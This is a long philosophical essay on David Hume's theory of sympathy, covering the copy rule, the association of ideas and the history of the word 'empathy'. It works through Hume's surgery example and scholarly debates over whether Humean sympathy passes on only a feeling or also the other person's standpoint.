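# Empathy as perspective-taking: Hume's account of sympathy and the modelling of other minds

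## What "sympathy" and "empathy" have meant

Empathy is the capacity to grasp what someone else thinks or feels and, on many definitions, to feel some of it too. Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to the Scottish philosopher and historian David Hume (1711–1776), who held that feelings and opinions pass from one person to another through a mechanism he called sympathy, and that moral judgement rests on it. Hume never used the word "empathy", which psychologists brought into English from German more than a century after his death. At first they used it largely for what people feel when they look at objects.

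### Hume's science of man

Hume planned *A Treatise of Human Nature* before he left college and published it anonymously, in three volumes, in 1739 and 1740. Its subtitle was "An Attempt to introduce the experimental Method of Reasoning into Moral Subjects", where "moral" covers more or less everything to do with the human mind and conduct. The first book is about the understanding, the second about the passions and the third about morals. Hume introduces sympathy in the second book and relies on it for much of the argument in the third. The public paid the *Treatise* little attention. In a notice to his *Essays, Literary, Moral and Political*, Hume admitted that he had published it too early, and he recast the material in later works.

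Hume argued in the *Introduction* that every science depends on human nature, even mathematics and physics, because human beings do the reasoning in all of them. A "science of man" therefore had to come first, and it had to rest on experience and observation. Someone can learn how one body affects another by putting them together and watching, but if he puts himself in a situation to study his own reactions, he will disturb them by studying them. Hume therefore collected his experiments from ordinary life, from the way people behave in company, in business and in their pleasures. His evidence for sympathy consists of familiar scenes, with no measurements, and he expected readers to check it against their own experience.

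### Impressions, ideas and the links between them

Hume called anything present to the mind a "perception", and in *Of the Origin of our Ideas* he divided perceptions into two kinds. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as they first appear. Ideas are the fainter images of these that people use in thinking and reasoning. A burnt finger gives an impression of pain, and thinking about the burn the next day gives an idea of that pain.

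Impressions differ from ideas in force and liveliness, which Hume also called vivacity. The red that someone pictures in the dark and the red that strikes the eye in sunshine differ, he wrote, "only in degree, not in nature". He allowed that in a fever, or in very violent emotion, ideas come close to impressions, and that some impressions are so faint that people mistake them for ideas. Memories sit in between, since they keep a good part of the original vivacity, while merely imagined things lose it. This matters a great deal for sympathy, because if vivacity is the only difference, an idea that gained enough of it would be an impression.

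Perceptions can also be simple or complex. The perception of an apple is complex because its colour, taste and smell can be told apart, even though they occur together. A complex idea need not be an exact copy of an impression. Hume could imagine a New Jerusalem with golden pavements and ruby walls, though he had never seen one, and he could not picture all the streets of Paris in their true proportions, though he had seen the city. Under Hume's copy rule, however, every simple idea, when it first appears, comes from a simple impression that corresponds to it and that it exactly represents.

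Hume argued for the rule by first claiming that every simple idea has an impression that resembles it, and every simple impression an idea. He challenged anyone who doubted this to produce a counterexample. Such a regular pairing cannot be chance, he reasoned, so one side must depend on the other, and the impressions always come first. We teach a child what scarlet is by showing the child something scarlet, rather than by trying to produce the sensation by first exciting the idea. As further evidence, he pointed out that people born blind have no ideas of colour, and that nobody can properly imagine the taste of pineapple without having tried it.

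Hume then described an exception himself. He imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue but one and is shown the others in order from deepest to lightest. The man will notice a gap, and Hume thought most people would agree that he can supply the missing shade from his own imagination. Hume judged the case too unusual to overturn the rule.

Applied strictly to feelings, the copy rule means that a person who had never been afraid could form no idea of someone else's fear, just as a person who has never tasted pineapple can form no idea of its taste. The missing blue suggests a slight exception, since a person who has known fear in many degrees might be able to work out one that he has never felt. Hume does not draw this parallel in that passage. In both cases, the observer has to build the idea of another person's feeling from his own past experience.

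In Hume's account, passions mostly arise from ideas. When we feel heat, hunger or pain, the mind keeps a copy of the sensation, which Hume called an idea. When that idea returns, it produces a new feeling, such as desire, aversion, hope or fear. Hume called these new feelings impressions of reflection, and the mind can copy them in turn. But fearing a remembered pain is different from feeling the pain again, and Hume insisted in the same pages that ideas do not produce the impressions they copy. Thinking of a colour, for example, does not make us see it. Sympathy, in which the idea of a passion becomes that passion, looks like an exception that Hume needed to explain.

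The explanation draws on his account of how one idea leads to another. The imagination is free to separate and recombine its materials as it likes, which is how poets arrive at winged horses and fiery dragons. Yet most thinking is not like that. It runs along regular paths, and Hume put this down to a "gentle force" that carries the mind from idea to idea by three relations:

- resemblance, as when one face brings to mind another like it;
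- contiguity, or nearness in time or place, as when the thought of one room in a house brings up the room next to it;
- cause and effect, as when the sight of a wound brings up the thought of pain.

Hume thought cause and effect was the strongest of the three relations and the widest in reach. He counted family ties under it, as well as a master's power over a servant. Objects can be linked through intermediate ones, but each step weakens the link, so the thought of a man leads more readily to his brother than to his fourth cousin. Hume compared the association of ideas to gravitation, calling it "a kind of Attraction" in the mental world, and said that he could not explain its causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions*, ideas can also gain vivacity through these relations.

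### From "sympathy" to "empathy"

In the eighteenth century, "sympathy" meant much more than feeling sorry for someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* lists agreement, pity, compassion, the transmission of feeling and suggestibility among the senses of the word's Greek ancestor. Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, described sympathy as a propensity to receive other people's inclinations and sentiments "by communication", even when they are contrary to one's own. In his account, seeing a cheerful face makes a person more serene, and seeing an angry one dampens their mood. People also pick up opinions this way, and children adopt every one they hear. Hume even used sympathy rather than climate to explain national character, because a country's climate stays the same for centuries while the temper of its people does not.

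Sympathy in this sense is a process, distinct from pity and from the feelings it passes on. Hume did not always use the word in this sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds at least four meanings in his writings, including the communication of feeling, contagion, the power of suggestion, and something close to benevolence. "Humean sympathy" is a convenient name for the central meaning, the process that turns an observer's idea of another person's feeling or opinion into that feeling or opinion itself. Adam Smith, the economist and moral philosopher, also used "sympathy" broadly. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he kept "pity" and "compassion" for fellow-feeling with sorrow, and wrote of bystanders who share joy, gratitude and resentment as well.

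The German word *Einfühlung*, literally "feeling into", has a separate history, in the theory of art. In the article *1909*, the literary scholar Rae Greiner traces the word from the Romantics, who used it for feeling one's way into nature, to the philosopher Robert Vischer's *Über das optische Formgefühl* (1873), a book on the optical sense of form. Vischer wrote of viewers who imagine drifting along with the clouds or climbing a fir tree, and so project the movements of their own bodies onto the object.

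Philosophers wanted the notion to explain how we perceive beauty. Many of them held that all knowledge rests on sense data. Beauty is not a sense datum in the way that red is, yet a sunset looks beautiful as directly as it looks red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, Theodor Lipps (1851–1914) answered that seeing an object sets off inner processes like those that accompany one's own bodily movement. Because viewers are attending to the object, they experience these processes as if they were in it, and if the processes feel life-affirming, the object looks beautiful.

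Lipps extended the account from objects to people. He held that someone who sees an angry face has an unnoticed tendency to imitate it, and through this inner imitation sees the anger in the face. This resembles Hume's remark that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another", which Lipps certainly knew, because he translated the *Treatise* into German while he was finishing his own work on aesthetics. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not borrow directly from what Hume said about sympathy, so the resemblance is better evidence that the two worked on the same problem than that Lipps took his account from Hume.

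Edward Titchener, a British psychologist at Cornell University, used the new English word "empathy" for *Einfühlung* in lectures at the University of Illinois in March 1909, and published the lectures that November, according to COVE's *Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes*. An earlier English version, "infeeling", had not caught on. Titchener formed "empathy" from the Greek *em* (in) and *pathos* (feeling), as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Empathy and the Danger of Inventing Words* explains. He reported that when he thought of pride or stateliness, he both saw a picture and acted the quality out "in the mind's muscles". At his laboratory, empathy meant projecting imagined movements, and the feelings that go with them, into a thing. The historian Susan Lanzoni (2012), in *Empathy in Translation*, concludes that it had nothing to do with understanding other minds.

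Titchener gets most of the credit for the translation, but James Ward at Cambridge offered the same one. The psychologist J. Mark Baldwin preferred "semblance", which, as Lanzoni notes elsewhere, he connected with play. The date of the word's first use is also somewhat uncertain. In *Understanding Others*, a review of Lanzoni's later book on the subject, Chaney reports that Lanzoni places the first uses by Ward and Titchener in 1908, while Jeffrey Aronson has found the word in an 1895 journal.

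The present meaning took hold after the Second World War, especially in social work and psychology. A test that Rosalind Dymond devised at Cornell in 1948 marks the change, since it treated empathy as getting another person's thoughts right. This nearly reverses Titchener's meaning, in which an observer puts something into an object rather than finding out what is already in someone else. In most present-day writing, "sympathy" has narrowed to concern for a person in trouble, which psychologists also call empathic concern. Greiner warns against making too much of the break between the two words, because Hume and Smith already wrote about imagination, inference and projection under the name "sympathy". This seems right, and what people now call empathy is arguably nearer to Hume's sympathy than to Titchener's empathy.

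### Three questions about one patient

One of Hume's examples shows how much these words have been used to cover. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he imagines being present at one of "the more terrible operations of surgery". Before it begins, he sees the instruments being prepared, the bandages laid out in order, the irons heating, and every sign of anxiety in the patient and the assistants. He writes that all this would have a great effect on his mind and excite the strongest pity and terror.

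Surgeons of the time had no anaesthetic, and Hume's readers would have known what the irons were for. Brown (2018), in *Surgery and Emotion*, quotes a correspondent from before anaesthesia on patients who entered the operating theatre feverish and already worn out, and for whom each further moment under the instruments became "an hour". In Hume's scene, the patient with whom the observer sympathises is afraid but has not yet felt the knife.

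According to Hume, no one perceives another person's passion directly. The observer infers the patient's fear from its causes, such as the irons, and its effects, such as a trembling voice. Whether the observer then becomes afraid too and whether the observer cares what happens to the patient are separate questions. The psychologist Daniel Batson, whom Greiner quotes, separates the question of how people know what others think and feel from the question of what moves them to respond. The second question does not distinguish sharing a feeling from caring about the person.

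The three do not always occur together. A hospital porter who has seen a hundred such mornings may know exactly how frightened the patient is and feel nothing. A visitor may catch the fear so badly that he can think only of leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that concern might not need shared fear, and that a detached recognition of someone's need might be enough. Even vividly imagining the patient's situation does not guarantee kindness, since, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out, a malevolent person could do the same and enjoy it.

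Hume's observer feels both pity and terror, which Hume names together as if they were one effect. Only the terror matches what the patient feels, since the patient isn't pitying anyone. A mechanism that reproduces another person's feeling in the observer could explain the terror but not the pity.

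## How Hume's sympathy works, step by step

Hume brought in sympathy to explain how someone else's opinion can change the way a person feels about himself. People are proud of their virtue, beauty or money, but in his view these things give them little pride unless other people think well of them too. *Of the love of fame* contains his fullest description of the mechanism, and he came back to it in the third book, with the surgery scene. Together, the two passages describe an inference, a transfer of vivacity, and the conversion of an idea into a passion.

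### From the hot irons to the terror

In Hume's surgery scene, the process starts when the observer infers the patient's fear from the irons or the trembling voice, and so forms an idea of it. Bohlin (2009) points out in *Sympathy, Understanding, and Hermeneutics in Hume's Treatise* that, for Hume, people learn any fact beyond what they have observed in essentially the same way. Someone who has often seen one billiard ball strike another comes to expect the second ball to move, without needing to know a law of motion. On this view, a visitor to the operating room needs only the habit of connecting such signs with fear.

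At this stage, the visitor believes that the patient is afraid. Hume writes that people first conceive the passion "to belong to another person", as they conceive any other matter of fact. The visitor's idea of the fear is already livelier than a daydream about fear would be, because the sight of the irons is an impression, and in Hume's theory an impression gives some of its vivacity to the ideas it brings to mind. But the visitor's idea is still only an idea, and the visitor need not feel anything yet.

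The rest of the vivacity comes from the visitor himself. Hume held that "the idea, or rather impression of ourselves" is always present to us, and that nothing could be livelier. Whatever the visitor connects with himself takes on some of this liveliness, and more of it if the connection is closer. These connections are the relations from Hume's theory of association. The patient resembles any observer because he is human, and he is in the same room as the visitor. The connection is stronger if he also shares the visitor's language, country or manners, and stronger still if he is the visitor's brother. Acquaintance helps too, and Hume thought that it works in the same way as education and custom. It follows that a brother should feel more terror than a fellow townsman, and a townsman more than a foreigner, even if all three are equally sure of what the patient feels. An operation in a distant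 city would hardly disturb any of them.

Resemblance also helps in another way, which Hume describes in discussing people's love for their relatives and friends. An observer whose temper already inclines him to a passion needs little to set it off, because he has "such materials as take fire from the least spark". A nervous visitor would catch the patient's fear sooner than a calm one would.

Finally, the idea gains the vivacity it lacked and becomes "the very passion itself", which Hume says produces as much emotion as a passion that arises in the ordinary way. Collier (2010) writes in *Hume's Theory of Moral Imagination* that Hume seems to have found this change uncontroversial. If an impression becomes an idea by losing vivacity, an idea should become an impression by gaining it. Hume mentions people who make themselves ill by constantly thinking about an illness. But he thinks that opinions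 and passions convert most easily, because passions depend more on the mind's own workings than sensations do. This would explain why the visitor is terrified but does not feel a burn.

All of this happens in an instant, but Hume wrote that it depends on "certain views and reflections" which the observer may not notice in himself. Borza (2019), in *Animating Sympathetic Feelings*, argues against commentators who consider the process completely automatic. In Borza's view, the observer, the target or even a third party can alter or strengthen it at several points. For example, a surgeon who covered the irons with a cloth would be altering it.

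### The poor man who moves away

Hume thought his account of fame probable in theory, but he wanted to check it against how people's passions actually behave. He observed that people care far more about praise from those they respect, and that they enjoy a wise man's praise more if he has known them for a long time. If they simply had an inborn desire for fame, he argued, a fool's praise would please them as much as a wise man's, since both are the opinions of another person. Praise also pleases people little unless it agrees with what they already think of themselves. A soldier cares little about being thought eloquent, and a bishop about being thought funny, because no amount of praise will persuade them that they have these qualities.

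The preference for wise admirers is weaker evidence than Hume took it to be. He says that people adopt others' opinions partly through sympathy and partly through reasoning, since they treat another person's judgement as a kind of argument. A wise man's praise might please more simply because he is more likely to be right. *In Praise of Self* (Martin, 2006) contrasts Hume's account of pride with the philosopher Donald Davidson's reconstruction of it as a theory about judgements. On Davidson's version, people should enjoy praise that they think they deserve, while on Hume's, as Martin reads him, it matters more how similar the admirer is to them. The preference for wise admirers doesn't show which account is right.

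Hume's best example is the poor man of good family. Such men, he observed, often leave their friends and country to do manual work among strangers, where nobody will suspect what family they come from. At home, the people who look down on such a man are both his relatives and his neighbours. After he moves, his relatives still despise him but are far away, and his new neighbours despise him but are strangers. Hume argued that the contempt hurts less because kinship and nearness are no longer combined in the same people. The man's belief that he deserves contempt could not alone explain the change, since he is just as poor wherever he lives. Hume concluded that these relations matter only because they help to turn the idea of someone's contempt into a feeling.

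This is almost an experiment, because the man's poverty stays the same while his relations to other people change. But what those people know about him also changes. Hume adds that the man hides his birth, so only he can compare his present life with his former one. His neighbours may also despise him less, since they see him as an ordinary workman. A fairer test would need strangers who knew his history.

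Hume also considered some awkward cases. Plagiarists enjoy praise they know they don't deserve, which seems to contradict what he had said about soldiers and bishops. Hume answered that they are engaged in "castle-building" and use other people's admiration to support the fantasy. Proud men are the most shocked by contempt, although they do not readily agree with it, and he attributed this to a clash between their own passion and the one they receive from others. These explanations are plausible, but if undeserved praise can please some people and not others, depending on what they are imagining, it is hard to see what observation could have counted against his account.

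### Strings and mirrors

Just before the surgery scene, Hume compares people to strings "equally wound up", where the motion of one spreads to the rest. The comparison fits his point about resemblance, because a string tuned to a different pitch would hardly respond. But one string moves another without any idea in between, so the comparison leaves out the visitor's inference that the patient is afraid. The visitor could still infer this from the irons if the patient lay silent behind a screen.

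Hume's image of minds as mirrors comes from *Of our esteem for the rich and powerful*, where he asks why people respect the rich even when they have nothing to gain from it. Of a hundred rich men he meets, he says, there is perhaps not one from whom he can expect any advantage. His answer is that the rich man takes pleasure in his possessions, and an onlooker shares that pleasure and esteems him for it. The rich man notices the esteem, sympathizes with it, and gets a second pleasure, which Hume calls vanity. The onlooker can then sympathize with that pleasure too. After this "third rebound", Hume says, the reflections become too faint and confused to tell apart.

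The reflections have to fade, because otherwise two people could increase each other's pleasure without limit. Hume gave no numbers, but if half of the strength survived each reflection, the rich man's pleasure would return to him at a quarter of its original strength, and after another round trip at a sixteenth. Yet Hume also thought that this second pleasure is the main reason people want to be rich, which seems hard to explain if it is so much weaker than the first. Perhaps having many admirers makes up for the difference. In the section on fame, Hume says that popular acclaim can please even a man who despises the crowd, because their numbers give them weight.

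Fear should rebound in the same way. If the patient sees terror on the visitor's face, he will catch some of his own fear back from the visitor.

### The self that Hume could not find

The transfer of vivacity depends on a lively impression of oneself, but in the first book Hume had denied that anyone has such an impression. He argued in *Of personal identity* that an impression of the self would have to stay the same throughout a person's life, because philosophers suppose that the self does. No impression does this, since pains, pleasures, griefs and joys follow one another. Whenever he looked into himself, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. He concluded that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". Under his copy rule, they can't have an idea of an unchanging self either, because there is no impression for it to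 copy.

In the same section, Hume distinguishes personal identity "as it regards our thought or imagination" from identity "as it regards our passions or the concern we take in ourselves", which might solve his problem. Identity in thought is about why people regard a series of changing perceptions as one person. Hume answers that the imagination moves so easily between related perceptions that it mistakes them for a single thing. Identity in the passions is about why people care about their own past and future, as when someone dreads an operation he will have next week. Hume says that this concern corroborates the identity people find in thought, because it makes distant perceptions influence one another.

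The distinction clears Hume of flatly contradicting himself, but it does not supply the impression that sympathy needs. Qu, in *Hume's Dispositional Account of the Self*, notes that Hume never explicitly discusses the self of the passions. When he mentions it in connection with pride, he calls it a succession of perceptions, which sounds like the bundle. Campolo, in *Unidentified Awareness*, thinks this description is right. Hume rejected a simple, unchanging thing behind the perceptions but kept people's awareness of the perceptions themselves, and in the second book he uses "self" for what they are aware of. In an appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume confessed that his account of personal identity had led him into a "labyrinth", but Campolo points out that he took back nothing about the self in the passions. Lecaldano (2002), in *The Passions, Character, and the Self in Hume*, says that little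 support remains for the view that the two books contradict each other.

Still, an awareness of many impressions is not obviously an impression of oneself, and Campolo leaves open why Hume calls it one. Qu reports two suggestions from other Hume scholars. Garrett takes a person's idea of the self to be an abstract idea that any of the person's impressions could stand for. Carlson suggests that an ordinary person's vague idea of himself might become lively enough to come close to an impression.

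Garrett's suggestion would make the source of vivacity ordinary, since the visitor could draw on whatever he happened to be feeling, such as the heat of the room. But then it is unclear why the self should be livelier than anything else, or why kinship should matter, since the heat of the room is no more closely related to a brother than to a stranger. The relations Hume relies on hold between people who have bodies, families and a place where they live.

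Qu finds a similar difficulty in Hume's account of pride and blame. People are proud only of qualities that last, and they can resent a cruel man while he is sound asleep, when on Hume's view he has no perceptions. Qu therefore proposes that the self of the passions is a bundle of dispositions to have perceptions, and that Hume was wrong to call it a succession of perceptions. This would give the visitor a lasting character that the patient's could resemble. However, nobody feels a disposition while it is inactive, so it seems a poor source of vivacity.

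Bohlin is harsher, and calls Hume's explanation of the conversion "entirely unsatisfactory", above all because it relies on an impression of the self. In Bohlin's alternative, which doesn't need that impression, the visitor imagines being prepared for surgery himself, becomes afraid, and understands the patient's fear by feeling it. There is no idea to convert, because the fear comes first. This removes the difficulty but reverses the order Hume gives in the surgery passage, where people infer the passion and sympathize as a result. Bohlin accepts that the inferential account is Hume's official one, but argues that Hume had good reasons to consider the alternative.

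Hume explained the mechanism in detail only in the *Treatise*. Borza notes that Hume says little about it in his later works on morals and the passions, and scholars have offered several explanations for this. One appealing guess is that he had difficulties with his account of the self.

### Why the visitor becomes afraid

Hume also uses vivacity to explain belief. For him, someone who believes that it is raining has a livelier idea of rain than someone who is only imagining it. So we might expect a livelier idea of the patient's fear to make the visitor more certain that the patient is afraid, but it isn't obvious why it should make the visitor afraid too.

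Martin observes that in the *Treatise* causal reasoning on its own never turns an idea into an impression. Someone may be certain that a fire will break out without seeming to see it. Hume knew that he was treating sympathy differently from causal reasoning, and called it "more surprising and extraordinary" than the ordinary operations of the understanding. But he thought the parallel between them supported his theory of belief. He argued that if several relations together can turn an idea completely into an impression, it is easy to see how cause and effect alone could enliven an idea.

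Part of Hume's explanation is that sympathy uses more relations than belief does. Cause and effect convince the visitor that the other person's fear is real, and that person's resemblance and nearness to him enliven his idea of the fear until he feels it himself. The other part is that passions arise easily from ideas. Hume wrote that a lively idea of a passion "becomes a kind of passion". On this view, thinking vividly about fear makes a person slightly afraid, though thinking vividly about a hot iron does not burn them.

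To explain why people can condemn cruelty in remote times without feeling much for the victims, Collier examines when vivid thoughts turn into feelings. Belief may explain why hypochondriacs feel ill, but it cannot be necessary, since Hume's man in an iron cage hung from a high tower trembles although he knows that the bars will hold him. Collier explains that this man can see the drop. Someone thinking about the emperor Nero's victims cannot see or hear them, so his ideas of their suffering stay ideas. The visitor, by contrast, can see the irons and the patient's face.

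Collier cites a brain-imaging experiment by Singer and colleagues (2004) as support for Hume's idea of mirroring. They stimulated volunteers' hands through electrodes and measured activity in the brain's "pain matrix". They found similar activity when the volunteers saw signs that someone dear to them was in pain. According to the paper's title, empathy for pain involves its affective components but not its sensory ones, which is close to Hume's claim that passions convert more easily than sensations. But the experiment does not show that the volunteers' sense of themselves supplied the feeling.

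Hume doesn't explain why the visitor comes to feel afraid himself. The visitor's idea has at least two parts, the fear and the person who has it. If both gain vivacity, he should end up with a firmer belief about the patient. To feel afraid himself, he needs the fear to gain vivacity without the rest. The hospital porter who feels nothing is also a problem for Hume's account. He is as near to the patient as the visitor is, resembles the patient as much, and has seen the irons far more often, so he ought to be terrified unless habit wears the feeling down in some other way.

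### Whose fear it is

Suppose the visitor is now afraid. For Hume, the feeling itself is not about the patient, because passions do not represent anything. In a passage Martin quotes, Hume says that being angry no more refers to anything else than being "thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high" does.

The ideas that come before and after a passion connect it to the world. Hume explained pride this way. The thought of a beautiful house, for example, raises pride in its owner, and the pride then turns his attention to himself. Hume called the house the cause of the pride and the self its object. If something similar holds for fear, the visitor's fear concerns the patient as long as the patient's situation raised it and it turns the visitor's thoughts back to the patient. It could just as well turn his thoughts to himself, and then he may only want to leave the room.

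Commentators describe the result of the conversion differently. Borza writes that the other person's passion soon appears to be completely the observer's own, as if it had arisen in his mind. Martin thinks that sympathy must keep track of whom the passion is directed at, and so cannot work like the panic that spreads through a primary-school class when one or two children become scared. In many cases, Martin argues, the observer's passion has to complement the target's instead of matching it. If someone is hurt and feels what Hume calls humility, which is directed at himself, the observer should feel pity, which is directed at the hurt person. Martin considers a toggle between self and other, which would make an idea of a self-directed passion produce an other-directed one, and vice versa.

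A toggle would explain the pity in the operating room. It would also fit praise, where an admirer's love for someone produces pride in that person. But it conflicts with Hume's statement that ideas of other people's passions become "the very impressions they represent". Martin also sees a problem with praise. In Hume's theory, the thought of one's own good quality has to cause the pride. If the admirer's love causes it directly, the quality plays no part, and a man praised for his courage would be proud of others' love instead of his courage.

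Martin believes Hume's later discussion contains a solution, and the section on fame already suggests one. Hume says there that if a man saw himself as his admirer sees him, he would first receive "a separate pleasure" and only then feel pride. On this reading, the man receives the admirer's favourable opinion and its accompanying pleasure through sympathy. He then thinks of his own courage with pleasure and becomes proud of it in the usual way. Pity might likewise be a further effect of the shared fear.

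Any such further step requires the visitor to remember which of them is about to have the operation. Collier quotes Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, where Hume writes that "No force of imagination can convert us into another person". Even if it could, Hume adds, we could not return to ourselves quickly enough to esteem that person as someone different from us. He was arguing against philosophers who traced all moral approval to self-interest, but the point also applies to pity. A visitor who took himself for the patient would have nobody else to pity. The visitor is unlikely to make this mistake while he can see the patient, because he keeps inferring the patient's fear even after he begins to feel it himself.

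## Does Hume's sympathy carry a feeling or a standpoint?

A patient waiting for surgery may be afraid, but he may also think that the surgeon is drunk, expect to be walking again by Easter, or wonder who will feed his children if he dies. These thoughts make up his standpoint, which is how the situation looks to him, given what he believes and wants. Sympathy, as Hume describes it, is meant to give a visitor the patient's fear, but readers of the *Treatise* disagree about whether it also gives the visitor any of the patient's standpoint.

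### Two readings of the *Treatise*

On the contagion reading, Humean sympathy passes on one feeling at a time, and only Adam Smith described perspective-taking. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The process starts with an idea of a passion that the target has at that moment, which the observer infers from signs such as a trembling voice.
2. After that, the idea only gains vivacity. Vivacity makes an idea more forceful, but it doesn't change what the idea is about.
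3. At no point does the observer have to imagine being in the target's situation.

It follows that a visitor who starts with an idea of fear ends up with fear and nothing else.

"Contagion" is a slightly unfair name for this, because people can catch a mood without knowing where it came from, whereas Hume's visitor knows from the start that the patient is afraid. But several scholars accept parts of the argument. *The Strength of Hume's "Weak" Sympathy* (Cunningham 2004) describes the basic process as a link to someone's current mental state, cut off from the rest of that person's life. James Farr, whom Bohlin quotes at length, insists on the third premise, calling the idea of projecting oneself into another person "completely alien" to Hume's account. He contrasts Hume with Smith and Edmund Burke, who both thought that sympathy puts us in someone else's place. However, Farr does not think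 that only feelings pass between people.

The standpoint reading starts from different evidence:

1. Observers sometimes feel a passion that the target does not have, so they can't have caught it from him.
2. What they feel in such cases suits his situation, so they must be responding to the situation.
3. They respond to it as it affects his interests, even when they have nothing to gain or lose themselves.
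4. They also take over other people's opinions, which are not feelings.

On this reading, Humean sympathy already takes in the target's situation and outlook, and Smith described more fully something that Hume had noticed.

Bohlin defends a version of this second reading. He distinguishes three things that Hume might have meant by sympathy. The observer might mimic the target's expression and pick up the mood that goes with it, imagine being in the target's place, or infer the target's feeling, which then becomes the observer's own. Mimicry would explain why a cheerful face cheers people up at once, but nobody can copy the face of a person he knows only from a history book, and Hume thought that readers sympathize with such people too. Bohlin is right that mimicry is not enough, but that leaves both imagination and inference, and inference is what Hume officially describes. We have to look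 at Hume's examples to choose between them.

### Blushing for a fool

In *Of the object and causes of love and hatred* and the sections after it, Hume gives several examples in which the observer has a feeling that the person observed does not. People blush for someone who behaves foolishly in front of them, even if he shows no shame and doesn't seem to know he is being foolish. They are happier for a man who inherits a fortune if he seems indifferent to it. They feel sorrier for a man in trouble if he bears it patiently, and sorrier still if his patience has freed him from all distress. A murder seems worse when the victim was asleep and felt safe. Hume adds that historians say an infant prince held by his enemies deserves more compassion the less he understands his condition.

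Hume explains these cases by habit. The observer sees a great misfortune, and his imagination runs "from the cause to the usual effect", which is sorrow. Most people would be miserable in that situation, and the imagination follows this general rule even when the man is an exception. The observer's idea of sorrow then turns into sorrow itself in the usual way. When the victim is asleep, the contrast between the danger and his sense of security makes the observer's feeling more violent.

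These examples refute the first premise of the contagion reading. The fool feels no shame for anyone to catch, just as a still string cannot set another in motion. The observer's feeling comes from the situation alone.

But the examples don't quite support the standpoint reading either, because the target's situation differs from his view of it. The fool may think he is being witty, and an observer who saw the evening as he does would be enjoying himself. Hume says that sympathy in such cases is "of a partial kind", since it views its object from one side only. The other side "wou'd entirely destroy that emotion" if the observer considered it. So the observer blushes only if he does not take up the fool's point of view.

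Hume may also have passed over an explanation that did involve changing places. Cunningham notes that Bernard Mandeville, a physician and satirist whom Hume praised in the introduction to the *Treatise*, had already discussed people who blush for others. According to Mandeville, we do this because we "make the Case of others too nearly our own" and react as if we had done the shameful thing ourselves. Cunningham does not claim to know whether Hume had this passage in mind, but if Hume did, his choice of a general rule over Mandeville's explanation is significant.

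### The house, the field and the miser

Hume's discussion of architecture contains the phrase that best suits the standpoint reading. A man showing a guest a house will point out how convenient the rooms are and how little space the stairs waste. These features please the guest, who will never live there or benefit from them. Hume explains that "We enter into his interest by the force of imagination", meaning the owner's interest, and feel the satisfaction that the house naturally gives the owner. Hume says the same of tables, saddles and ploughs. He adds that an overgrown plain might look as beautiful as a hill covered with vines, but not to someone who knows what each is worth.

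The guest's pleasure depends on the owner's interests, as the third premise of the standpoint reading requires. But the guest needs to know almost nothing about this owner, only that people like convenient rooms. If the owner secretly hated the house because his wife had died in it, the guest would be just as pleased with the stairs. In the same passage, Hume says that a badly balanced figure in a painting is unpleasant because it suggests a fall and the pain of falling. He attributes this to sympathy too, although a painted figure has no outlook to share.

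His remarks about misers are better evidence. A miser will probably never spend his money, so it is strange that people respect him for having it. But to the miser, the power to buy things seems "perfect and entire". Hume argues that others must first receive this sentiment from him by sympathy, and that otherwise they would have only a feeble idea of the pleasures his money could buy. The observer picks up how the money looks to its owner, and it looks that way only because of an illusion that the observer would not have had by himself. This comes close to sharing a standpoint. The argument is curious, though, and Hume expected some readers to find it "too subtile and refin'd".

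Hume says that people's minds reflect one another's opinions as well as their passions, and Farr takes this to show that sympathy is a way of understanding people. Hume's theory does make opinions easy to pass on, because he thinks that a belief is just a lively idea. If the patient thinks that the surgeon is drunk, the visitor forms an idea of this opinion, the idea becomes livelier, and the visitor comes to think so too.

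Adopting someone's opinion is different from seeing things from his standpoint, though. Suppose the visitor has just watched the surgeon turn down a glass of wine, and knows that the surgeon is sober. He can still work out how the operation must look to a patient who thinks the surgeon is drunk. To do this, he has to keep the patient's belief in mind without sharing it, and work out what it would lead the patient to fear and want. Hume's account of how opinions spread doesn't explain how anyone does that, because when that process succeeds, the visitor also believes that the surgeon is drunk.

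### Limited and extensive sympathy

Hume saw that sharing a momentary feeling was not enough to explain pity. Pity is painful, and in his theory a pain that comes from thinking about a person normally makes us dislike that person. He explains contempt for the poor this way. We share a little of their discomfort and think less of them for it. By the same reasoning, we ought to hate everyone we pity. Hume admitted that this looked like a contradiction in his system, because pity always has some tenderness in it.

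Hume's solution was to distinguish two degrees of sympathy. In limited sympathy, the observer shares only one painful feeling that the target has now. In extensive sympathy, the observer also enters into the target's past and future, including merely possible events, and shares in the target's good fortune as well as the bad.

Cunningham reconstructs the second process in steps. In the operating room, the patient's fear strikes the visitor so forcefully that the idea of it has more vivacity than it needs to become fear. The surplus vivacity spreads to related ideas, such as the pain the patient will soon feel, his recovery, and his life afterwards. If there is enough of it, these ideas become feelings too. Hume compares this to water pipes, which "can convey no more water than what arises at the fountain". If the first impression is weak, the visitor feels a little of the fear and doesn't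 think about the patient's future.

The visitor is now pleased by the thought of the patient's recovery and pained by the thought of his death, as someone who loved him would be. Hume thought the mind moves easily from one desire to another with the same direction, so the visitor ends up wishing the patient well. As further evidence, he describes two merchants in different parts of the world who go into partnership. They come to love each other simply because they gain and lose together, while two men competing for work in a town that can support only one of them come to hate each other.

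This gives Hume an explanation of the pity in the surgery scene, since a strong enough terror can lead on to goodwill.

In Hume's account, whether sympathy produces contempt or compassion depends on how strong the first feeling is. People look down on a peasant but feel compassion for a beggar in great misery. They despise the inhabitants of a barren country but wish the people of a burnt city well. An even stronger feeling prevents compassion. Spectators often become fond of criminals on their way to the scaffold and imagine them unusually handsome, but someone watching a man on the rack is too horrified to feel any tenderness. This would explain why the visitor who catches the patient's fear so badly can think only of leaving.

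These observations are shrewd, but together they make the theory hard to test. Hume names some things that strengthen sympathy, such as nearness and the degree of misery. But he doesn't say how much misery it takes to turn contempt into pity, or pity into horror, so he could make almost any reaction fit the theory afterwards.

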